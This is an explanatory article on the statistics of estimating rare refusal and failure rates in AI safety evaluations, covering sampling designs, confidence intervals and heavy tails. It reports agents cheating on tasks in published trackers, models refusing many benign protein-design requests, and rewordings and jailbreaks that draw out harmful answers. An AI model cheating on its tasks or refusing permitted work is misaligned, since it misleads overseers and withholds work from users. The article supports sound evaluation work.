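# Estimating rare refusal and failure rates in AI models when not every condition can be tested

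## What is being estimated, and why can the whole grid not be run?

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something that its developers or users do not want. The evaluator sends the model a set of requests, collects the outputs, and has a person or a program decide which are bad. This works well for common behaviour. If a model refuses a third of harmless chemistry questions, a few dozen questions will reveal it. Rare behaviour is much harder to measure. A model that misbehaves once in ten thousand outputs will probably produce no bad outputs in a test of a thousand, but it will produce about a hundred a day in a service that handles a million daily requests. Other failures happen often, but only under an unusual combination of language, instructions and tools that the evaluator may never have tried.

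### Conditions, runs and failures

Evaluators deliberately test the same request in several languages, with and without tools, and under several system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message). Each variable is a factor, and its settings are its levels. A condition is one combination of levels, such as a given request in Swahili under a given system prompt with web search on. The set of all combinations is the condition grid, which statisticians call a full factorial.

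A run is one sampled output in one condition, together with the verdict on it. The judge is the person, classifier or language model that gives the verdict. A failure is a run that shows the behaviour the evaluator is counting. When the model acts as an agent and takes many actions in a row, the run is the whole sequence, or trajectory. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts cheating by agents with an automated monitor that marks whether the model cheated anywhere in each trajectory. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute presents its figures as lower bounds.

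The number of runs in a full grid is the number of prompts multiplied by the numbers of models, system prompts and repeats, so it grows quickly. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each, under one neutral system prompt, which took about 13,400 runs. They also wrote four alternative system prompts to test whether the system prompt mattered. Running the full benchmark with all four would have taken another 53,580 runs, so they tested them on 36 prompts and five models instead. Refusal rates for the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points across the alternatives. Rates for the other three models changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because of one system prompt that told the model to refuse when in doubt.

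### When a refusal is a failure

Refusing a benign request is a failure, but refusing a harmful one is the wanted behaviour, so a refusal rate means little until you know which requests were harmful. RefusalBench groups its prompts into 47 matched triples. The three prompts in a triple share a task but differ in target protein, which is an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), or a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism (dual-use, meaning open to both research and harm). Weidener and colleagues compute Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. J is 1 if a model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often.

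| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign | Dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly every prompt, which gave it the highest refusal rate of the 19 models in May 2026. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J. The newer of the two Claude versions refuses more overall, but the older one already refused every dual-use prompt, so most of the increase comes from refusing benign requests.

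J also has a weakness, because it depends on which requests are counted as "harmful". The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose, so whether a model should refuse them is debatable. When Weidener and colleagues substituted 15 requests written to deserve refusal, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922. It is safer to decide for each request which response is the failure, and to measure the rates of unwanted refusals and harmful answers separately.

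Five runs per prompt are enough to reveal contrasts this large, but they are nearly useless for measuring rare refusals. The smallest nonzero refusal rate that five runs can produce is 20%, and a prompt that the model refuses one time in a hundred will produce no refusals in five runs 95% of the time. Pooling the prompts helps only a little, because Llama 3.3 70B's overall rate of 0.1% rests on a single refusal in about 705 runs. Weidener and colleagues call their own design "insufficient to characterise tail behaviour in low-refusal models".

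### Estimates and intervals

The true rate is a fixed number that the evaluator does not know. An estimator is a rule for calculating an estimate of that rate from a batch of runs, and the simplest one divides the number of failures by the number of runs. If the whole evaluation were repeated thousands of times with fresh randomness, the estimates would vary. Bias is the difference between their average and the true rate. Variance is their mean squared distance from their own average, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. For rare events it helps to divide the standard error by the true rate, which gives the relative standard error, because an error of one in ten thousand is negligible when the rate is one half but as large as the rate itself when the rate is one in ten thousand.

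A confidence interval is a range that the evaluator computes from the runs to express this uncertainty. Its coverage is the proportion of those imagined repetitions in which the range contains the true rate. An honest 95% interval has coverage of at least 95% at the sample size actually used and under the evaluator's stated assumptions.

The most familiar method fails this test badly for rare events. It takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the same runs. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator makes 1,000 runs. In about 90% of repetitions there are no failures, so the estimate and the standard error are both zero, and the interval contains only zero. The supposed 95% interval therefore covers the true rate only about 10% of the time. Exact binomial intervals do better, as does the Wilson score interval that Weidener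 and colleagues use, which keeps some width even when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. Seven of their models refused the 15 clearly harmful requests in all 75 runs, and the interval for each model's refusal rate is 95.1% to 100%, which still allows a failure rate of nearly 5%.

### Two sources of chance

Even that interval may be too optimistic, because the 75 runs came from only 15 requests. Chance enters an evaluation twice: once in which conditions the evaluator happens to test, and again in which output the model happens to sample in each. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise. They add up by the law of total variance. Write $p_c$ for the condition rate, the probability that a run in condition $c$ is a failure, and let $Y$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 otherwise. For one run in a randomly drawn condition,

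$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(p_c) + \operatorname{E}[p_c(1-p_c)].$$

The first term measures how much the conditions differ from one another. The second measures the model's inconsistency within a condition. If the evaluator draws $m$ conditions independently and makes $k$ runs in each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_c)}{m} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p_c(1-p_c)]}{mk}.$$

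Raising $k$ shrinks only the second term. Wang gives an example in which only the first term is present. A model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets half of all possible true-or-false questions right. Its score on a fresh set of 100 questions still has a standard deviation of 5 questions, and repeating the runs on the same set would never reveal this.

Whether the first term belongs in the interval depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, the usual formula (the standard deviation of the question scores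 divided by the square root of the number of questions) is valid for the wider population but gives needlessly wide intervals for the fixed set.

A condition grid falls between these cases. Wang calls data noise irreducible because nobody can list all the questions that might have been in a benchmark. An evaluator can list every condition in a grid, so running them all would remove this noise, but it returns when only some of them are tested.

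### Which rate?

"The failure rate" can refer to at least four quantities, and a method that estimates one of them well may say nothing about another.

The grid-average rate, $\bar p = \sum_c w_c p_c$, is the mean of the condition rates, weighted by how much the evaluator thinks each condition matters. The weights add up to 1. Most published figures are of this type. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs on ordinary tasks in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. Astra's average would be the same whether it cheated 0.8% of the time in every scenario or 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others. The difference would matter to a customer whose work resembles the bad scenario. The averages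 are also uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports five repeats of each variant and an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%.

That customer needs the second quantity, the rate in each separate condition. Someone worried about attackers may want the third, the worst-condition rate, because an attacker can search for the worst condition and keep using it. This rate is the highest $p_c$ in the grid, so it covers only the conditions that the evaluator thought to include.

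The fourth quantity is the chance of at least one failure in deployment. If a model serves $n$ requests, each from a condition drawn independently according to the weights, that chance is $1-(1-\bar p)^n$. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, the chance of a break within one attempt is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, because attackers learn from the ones that fail.

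### A grid with known rates

Nobody knows the true condition rates of a real model, so it is hard to check a method's answer against real data. The following example instead uses invented rates, fixed in advance. An evaluator has 120 requests, 10 system prompts, 8 languages, 5 framings (ways of presenting the request, such as a role-play) and 5 tool set-ups. This gives 120 × 10 × 8 × 5 × 5 = 240,000 conditions, all with equal weight. The budget is 50,000 runs. The requests are all of one kind, so "failure" means the same thing throughout, and the judge makes no mistakes. The evaluator does not know the rates in this table.

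| Conditions | Share of grid | Condition rate | Share of the grid-average rate | Runs to measure one such condition to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 237,600 | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9% | about 100 million |
| 2,160 | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2% | about 100,000 |
| 240 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 900 |

One run in every condition would produce 0.24 + 2.16 + 24 = 26.4 failures on average. Dividing by 240,000 gives a grid-average rate of 1.1 in 10,000, and 91% of it comes from 0.1% of the conditions. The worst-condition rate is 1 in 10, about 900 times the average. These figures are only one possibility, and finding out how unevenly real models' failures are spread requires testing. The average would be the same whether the 240 bad conditions all shared a language and a system prompt or were scattered over the grid.

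The chance of seeing a failure in deployment depends on how requests are spread across conditions, as well as on the average failure rate. If 1,000 requests each come from a freshly drawn condition, the chance of at least one failure is 10.4%. If a customer picks one condition at random and sends all 1,000 requests there, the chance is only 0.8%, although the expected number of failures is 0.11 in both cases. That customer will almost certainly see no failures, but with bad luck will see about a hundred.

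Differences between conditions make up 9% of the variance of a single run here, and the model's inconsistency within conditions makes up the other 91%. Even so, a run in a new condition improves the estimate of the average more than a repeat does, because it reduces the variance from both sources, while a repeat reduces only the variance from inconsistency. Five runs in each of 10,000 random conditions give an estimate with 36% more variance than one run in each of 50,000.

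Running the whole grid once would take 240,000 runs, nearly five times the budget. It would also measure individual conditions poorly, since only about 24 of the 240 worst conditions would show a failure.

Measuring conditions properly costs far more. With $n$ runs in a condition whose rate is $p$, the share of failures has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so the relative standard error is

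$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

Setting this to 10% and solving for $n$ gives $n = 100(1-p)/p$. For a condition with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about a million runs, because the evaluator needs about 100 failures and each takes 10,000 runs on average. Spending the entire budget of 50,000 runs on that condition would yield about five failures and a relative standard error of 45%. Measuring all 240,000 conditions in the constructed grid to the same 10% precision would take about 24 trillion runs, nearly all of them in conditions that fail once in a million runs.

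## What does plain random sampling guarantee, and what does it cost?

Estimating the average failure rate over a grid takes far fewer runs than estimating the rate for each condition separately. In plain Monte Carlo, the evaluator draws a condition at random in proportion to its weight, runs the model once, judges the output, and repeats the process with a new draw. The estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. Each run fails with probability $\sum_c w_c p_c$, which is the grid-average rate $\bar p$, so the estimate is unbiased. This is true no matter how unevenly failures are spread across the grid, and the evaluator doesn't need to predict which conditions are dangerous.

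### Precision depends on the number of failures

The number of failures in $n$ independent runs follows a binomial distribution, as it would in a single condition, so the relative standard error takes the same form as before:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar p}{n\bar p}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\bar p}}.$$

The approximation works because $1-\bar p$ is almost 1 when failures are rare. The expected number of failures is $n\bar p$, so the relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of that number. In the constructed grid, 50,000 runs at a failure rate of 1.1 in 10,000 produce 5.5 failures on average, and the relative standard error is 43%.

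The formula does not include the size of the grid, so a grid with a thousand times as many conditions and the same average failure rate would need no more runs. Sampling is expensive here because failures are rare. Finding the 100 failures needed for a relative error of 10% would take about 910,000 runs, or 18 times the budget. Halving the error would take four times as many runs, and a failure rate ten times lower would take ten times as many.

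Avoiding repeat draws of the same condition would help very little. Running 50,000 distinct conditions would cover 21% of the grid and remove 21% of the variance that comes from differences between conditions. Those differences account for only 9% of the total variance, so the relative error would fall from 43% to 42%.

### Why the usual interval fails

The standard way to put error bars on an evaluation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged AI researchers to report such error bars, which most published scores lacked at the time. For a share $\hat p$ of failures in $n$ runs, the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, so the interval has zero width when no run fails.

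The interval can still miss the true rate when the sample contains a few failures. With 50,000 runs of the constructed grid, it contains the true rate only when the evaluator sees between 3 and 12 failures, which happens about 91% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from samples with two failures or fewer, where the whole interval lies below the true rate, and underestimating the failure rate is the worse error in a safety evaluation.

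*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the method on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. This figure understates the problem for rare events, because the true rates were drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and very few of them were small. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) calculated this coverage at fixed small rates. With 600 runs, it is 93% for a rate of 1 in 100, 45% for 1 in 1,000 and 6% for 1 in 10,000.

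Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval whose prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Both did well in their simulations, but neither reaches its stated coverage at every rare rate. Suppose the true rate is 3.4 in a million and the evaluator makes 50,000 runs. There is a 16% chance of at least one failure, which would put the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval above the true rate, so the interval's coverage is only 84%. The Bayesian interval, if it leaves 2.5% of the probability at each end, has a lower end of about 5 in 10 million even when no run fails, so it would almost always exclude a true rate of 1 in 10 million.

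### Exact intervals and the rule of three

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the bell curve and works directly from the binomial distribution. Suppose the evaluator sees $x$ failures in $n$ runs. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $x$ or more would:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025.$$

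The upper limit falls below the true rate only when the failure count is improbably low, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. The lower limit rises above the true rate at most 2.5% of the time too. The interval therefore contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the rate and sample size, provided the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance and drew them independently.

Five failures in 50,000 runs give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of roughly 3 to 23 in 100,000. The constructed grid's true rate, 11 in 100,000, lies inside it, but the upper limit is about seven times the lower one. At this rate and sample size, the interval's coverage is about 98% rather than 95%, because failures come in whole numbers and the chance of missing the true rate on each side cannot be set to exactly 2.5%. The extra coverage requires more runs. McGrath and Burke calculate that measuring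 a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 40% takes about 340,000 runs with Clopper-Pearson and about 240,000 with the usual formula.

When no run fails, the lower limit is zero and the evaluator may care only about the upper one. Putting the whole 5% on that side gives $(1-p_U)^n=0.05$, so

$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. Medical researchers use the same bound for small trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for that purpose. For 50,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound is 6 in 100,000.

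A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side, which raises the bound to about 3.7 divided by $n$, or 7.4 in 100,000. The evaluator should choose between this interval and the rule of three before seeing the results. Someone who normally reports two-sided intervals but switches to the rule of three whenever no run fails can end up with coverage of about 94% instead of 95%.

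A reader can't tell from an upper bound how far a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should shift their opinion. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares how probable a clean result is under two candidate rates. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, a clean result is about 1.3 times as probable at a rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate. It is about 14 times as probable at 1 in 200 as at 1 in 100. With 50,000 runs, a clean result is about 12 times as probable at 1 in 20,000 as at 1 in 10,000. The factor of two between the candidate rates is a convention, and a bigger gap would make any clean result look like stronger evidence.

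### A lower limit that holds with certainty

If a random sample contains no failures, it cannot show that the true failure rate is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) starts from Clopper-Pearson and tries to overcome this limitation for a single fixed prompt.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The possible responses therefore form a tree, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. Nazeri and colleagues search part of this tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find. The unexplored part can only add to this sum, so the sum is a lower limit on the true failure rate and needs no confidence level. When the judge marks a partial response as harmful, the search stops there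 and counts the probability of the whole branch. This assumes that no later words can make the response harmless.

The tree is much too large to search without guidance, so the researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses and compute the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two groups. The search then favours probable branches whose activations point in the harmful direction. A badly chosen direction would waste computing time but could not make the limit wrong.

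In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total. At a temperature of 0.8 (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens), random sampling found no harmful responses, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate of harmful responses was 0 to 4.9%. The tree search gave a lower limit of 6 in 10 million. For Microsoft's Phi-4, on a similar question, the highest lower limit was 3 in 100 trillion, and the upper limit was about 28%.

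The search proves that a failure is possible and produces an example of it, but it does not determine the rate precisely. For Llama, the lower and upper limits in that experiment differ by a factor of about 80,000. The upper limits still come from ordinary sampling, and they are high because 1,000 tokens allow very few responses. An upper limit of 26.4%, the usual figure for Phi-4, corresponds to about 12 responses. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities. Because it treats one prompt at a time, it adds almost nothing to the grid average. A lower limit of 6 in 10 million for one of 240,000 equally weighted conditions guarantees only that the average is at least 2.5 in a trillion.

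### Many conditions once, or few conditions often?

So far every run has gone to a freshly drawn condition. An evaluator could instead draw $m$ conditions and make $r$ runs in each, for a total of $n=mr$. With that total held fixed, the variance formula given earlier becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(r\operatorname{Var}(p_c)+\operatorname{E}[p_c(1-p_c)]\Big).$$

Only the term multiplied by $r$ changes, and it grows with each repeat, so one run per condition is best when the total number of runs is the only limit. The table applies the formula to the constructed grid, where $\operatorname{Var}(p_c)$ is about 1 in 100,000 and $\operatorname{E}[p_c(1-p_c)]$ is about 1 in 10,000.

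| Conditions drawn | Runs in each | Relative standard error | Chance of seeing no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 43% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 23% |
| 100 | 500 | 290% | 60% |

All four designs require the same amount of testing and give unbiased estimates. But a sample of 1,000 conditions has a 37% chance of containing none of the 240 worst ones, in which case the estimate will be far too low, however many times each condition is repeated. If the sample contains exactly one, its 50 runs yield about five failures on average, which puts the estimate near the true rate. If it contains two, the estimate is about twice the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson guarantee also does not hold here, because repeats within a condition are not independent draws from the grid.

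Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, $1+(r-1)\rho$, the factor by which $r$ repeats per condition inflate the variance. Here $\rho$ is the share of a single run's variance that comes from differences between conditions. In the constructed grid, $\rho$ is 0.09, so 50 repeats per condition multiply the variance by about 5.5.

The same formula covers any group of similar test items. Qiu (2026) measured the effect on real benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The score on 100 school maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Programming tasks from the same software project resemble each other much less. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects, rather than at random from the whole benchmark, raised the standard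 deviation by only 25%.

The argument for single runs weakens if each new condition costs something to set up. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best number of repeats when a new condition costs $c_p$ and a run costs $c_g$:

$$r^*=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{E}[p_c(1-p_c)]}{\operatorname{Var}(p_c)}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

Sixteen models each attempted 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems. For the median model, even unlimited repeats could narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. If adding a problem took the same resources as ten runs, the best number of repeats per problem would be about two.

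Rare failures are less predictable from run to run, because even the worst conditions in the constructed grid fail only one time in ten. With the same costs, the formula gives ten repeats per condition for this grid. But a grid seldom has such costs, because once someone has translated the 120 requests into eight languages and written the system prompts, testing a new combination only requires running it.

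Miller's advice to repeat questions several times was meant for a benchmark with a fixed list of questions that the evaluator runs in full. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across those questions, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the estimate by a third. When most of a grid is still unsampled, an evaluator gains more by using the second run to test a new condition.

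### Repeats as a check on the interval

Repeats can still help by showing how consistent the model is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider an evaluator who has planned several runs of every task but can carry out only some of them. They estimate the average over all the planned runs, whose random seeds are fixed. They call an interval honest if it has the stated coverage for every possible set of outcomes.

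If the model always gives the same result on a given task, one run per task yields the exact average. The evaluator cannot know this from single runs, which would look the same if the model succeeded on only some attempts at each task, so the interval must allow for both possibilities. Cheng and colleagues prove that with one run per task, the interval's average width can shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ tasks, even when the estimate is exact. If the evaluator repeats a fixed fraction of the tasks and the repeats all agree, the width can shrink like $1/M$.

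They tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with 880 tasks, using five runs of each task for each of 16 model configurations. Their design runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, for a total of 1,100 runs. The number of disagreements between paired runs sets the width of the interval. Compared with 1,100 runs drawn at random from all 4,400, the intervals were narrower on average in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. On agents that had up to two attempts per run, however, the same method gave narrower intervals than random sampling in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

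It also doesn't suit rare failures. If all 1,100 runs succeed, a simpler interval that Cheng and colleagues also provide, calculated from the disagreement count alone, still extends 0.96 percentage points from the estimate. An exact interval from 1,100 random runs without a failure has an upper limit of 0.27%. The random sample gives a tighter bound because a binomial count varies very little when the rate is close to zero, and the exact interval reflects this automatically. The budget for the constructed grid is also too small to cover every condition.

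### What a random sample reveals about the worst condition

An upper bound on the average does limit how many bad conditions there can be. Let $s$ be the weighted share of conditions whose failure rate is at least $q$. Those conditions alone contribute at least $sq$ to the average, so

$$s\le\frac{\bar p}{q}.$$

If 50,000 runs produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 in 100,000 for $\bar p$. At most 0.06% of the grid, or about 144 conditions, can then have a failure rate of 1 in 10 or more. If five runs fail, the two-sided upper limit is 23 in 100,000, which allows about 560 such conditions, compared with the 240 actually in the constructed grid.

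Setting $q$ to 1 shows that this doesn't bound the worst-condition rate. After 50,000 runs without a failure, 14 conditions could still fail every time. If only one condition always failed and the rest never did, 50,000 independent draws would miss it 81% of the time. That condition would add only 4 in a million to the average failure rate, but an attacker who found it would succeed on every attempt.

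Concentrating the runs on fewer conditions loosens even the bound on the share. If 50 runs on each of 1,000 conditions produce no failures, as many as 720 conditions in the grid could still have a failure rate of 1 in 10 or more, five times the limit from single runs.

The highest failure rate in the sample is not a reliable estimate of the worst-condition rate. With one run per condition, every observed rate is either 0% or 100%, and most of the conditions that show 100% in the constructed grid actually fail one time in ten. The evaluator can make fresh runs of a condition that failed. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10, 900 fresh runs would measure that rate with a relative standard error of 10%. This would give a sound lower limit on the worst-condition rate, but an upper limit would require some knowledge of the untested conditions.

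## How unevenly are failures spread, and what does that do to an interval?

The constructed grid has 91% of its failures in 0.1% of its conditions, but those rates are invented. Measuring the real pattern requires running many conditions many times, and most of the evidence comes from small open models answering openly harmful requests. In these models, a minority of requests produces most of the failures, but many other requests also fail at rates too low to distinguish from zero with a handful of runs.

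### The same request ten thousand times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful queries to five safety-trained models without any jailbreak (a trick for getting around safety training). For each query, they collected 10,000 outputs at a temperature of 1.0, plus one "greedy" output, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The table gives the share of queries with at least one harmful answer.

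| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The columns differ in decoding method as well as the number of outputs, so repeated sampling may not explain the whole gap. But the share rose steadily for every model as the number of sampled outputs grew.

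This share is not a failure rate. With $k$ runs in every condition, its expected value is

$$\sum_c w_c\left[1-(1-p_c)^k\right].$$

The expected share of conditions that fail at least once in $k$ runs each equals the grid-average rate when $k=1$. For large $k$, it is roughly the share of conditions whose failure rate exceeds $1/k$, so it grows with the number of runs while the average rate stays the same. In the constructed grid, it would rise from 0.011% after one run per condition to about 2% after 10,000.

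Uneven failure rates can also reverse the ranking of two models as the number of outputs per query grows. Suppose model A answers harmfully half the time on 1% of queries and never on the rest, while model B answers harmfully once in 1,000 outputs on every query. Model A's average failure rate is five times as high, but after 10,000 outputs per query it has failed at least once on only 1% of queries, and model B on practically all of them. Angell and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered fewer queries harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per query, and more beyond that.

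Counting a query as failed if any of its thousands of outputs fails also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a query with no harmful answers has a 63% chance of being counted. Olmo's rate of 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rarer than that on its answers. If they were equally likely on every query, they occurred in at most about 2 in 100,000 answers. Other models' answers may be harder to judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a large effect in a test where a model answered 50 requests 100 times each. A check for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, while manual inspection found one on only about 42% of them.

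*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports the average failure rate across 5,694 prompts and the number of prompts that failed at least once. When the runs per prompt increased from 5 to 150, the unsafe-response rate of Google's Gemma 3n E4B stayed at 0.63%, but the number of prompts with an observed failure rose from 84 to 290. Those 290 prompts, 5% of the total, failed in about 12% of their runs on average. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate moved from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of failing prompts rose from 771 to 1,554, or 27% of the total. Failures are concentrated in both models, but much less than in the constructed grid. Nobody has published a comparable count for a frontier model, whose failures are rarer and may be more concentrated.

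### Refusals that flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every output as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label varied across the 20 answers on 18% of prompts for Gemma 3 12B and 28% for Qwen3 8B, with the other two models in between.

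Some of these flips are between refusal and partial compliance, and counting both as refusal lowers the average flip rate across the models from 24.9% to 11.4%. Flips between seeds were also less common at lower temperature. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts flipped at temperature zero, compared with 13% to 24% at 1.0. A few flips came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to identical text on 9 of the 154 prompts where Qwen 2.5's five temperature-zero outputs matched exactly.

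Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed), compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen's explanation is that safety training sets clear limits on self-harm but vague ones on reproducing copyrighted text.

A prompt that is refused 20 times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. Many of the "stable" prompts could therefore be like those in the experiment by Angell and colleagues that failed only after thousands of samples. Shorter tests rule out even less. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt–model pairs showed no failure in three runs, which allows a failure rate of up to 63% for each of those pairs.

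Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt to give each prompt its correct majority label, not to estimate an average. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run agreed with the majority of 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts, and three runs agreed with it on 95.1%.

### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query often changed a model's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an evaluator can't safely test a few wordings and assume the rest have similar rates. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 queries. They estimated each failure rate by importance sampling, which draws outputs from a deliberately less safe version of the model and corrects for the substitution. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer in about 0.02% of outputs when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but in 45% when asked how xenophobic beliefs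 can be "most potently spread".

The second figure is the highest of 25 estimates, so it is likely to be an overestimate. But ordinary sampling supports the general finding. On a subset of 100 queries, with 100 outputs per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and 61% of the worst rewordings. The smallest estimates are harder to trust. Phi-4's estimated rate on one original query is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of ordinary samples.

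Stronger models are also sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of the time overall, but for about a third of the prompts they normally refused, they failed to refuse at least one rewording with the same meaning. The kind of material requested mattered far more than the style of the rewording.

Failures also cluster on shared features. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) covers 213,475 prompts per model, mostly translations of harmful requests into 60 languages. For 2.2% of the request templates, every variant broke the safeguards of the open model Apertus-70B. If failures were independent, this would have happened for only 0.02% of templates.

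Averages are steadier than this suggests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected responses from 13 models twice. On the 138 queries common to both rounds, the refusal rates had a correlation of 0.975 and differed by an average of 3 percentage points. That is good agreement for common refusals, but 3 points is hundreds of times the failure rate in the constructed grid.

### Three problems called "heavy-tailed"

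People often call such patterns heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large values dominate an average or a variance. The term covers three different problems: a quantity may have no average, have an average but no finite variance, or have both but be very lopsided.

Harm weighted by severity may have no stable average. Large losses are commonly modeled with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss above $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents. At 0.65, collecting ten times as many losses typically makes their average about 3.5 times as high, so the average doesn't settle as data accumulate. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that no one can be sure a real dataset comes from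 such a model. It is still an open question whether losses from AI agents follow this pattern. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insuring such agents, treats heavy-tailed losses as a possibility if little is done to control extreme risks.

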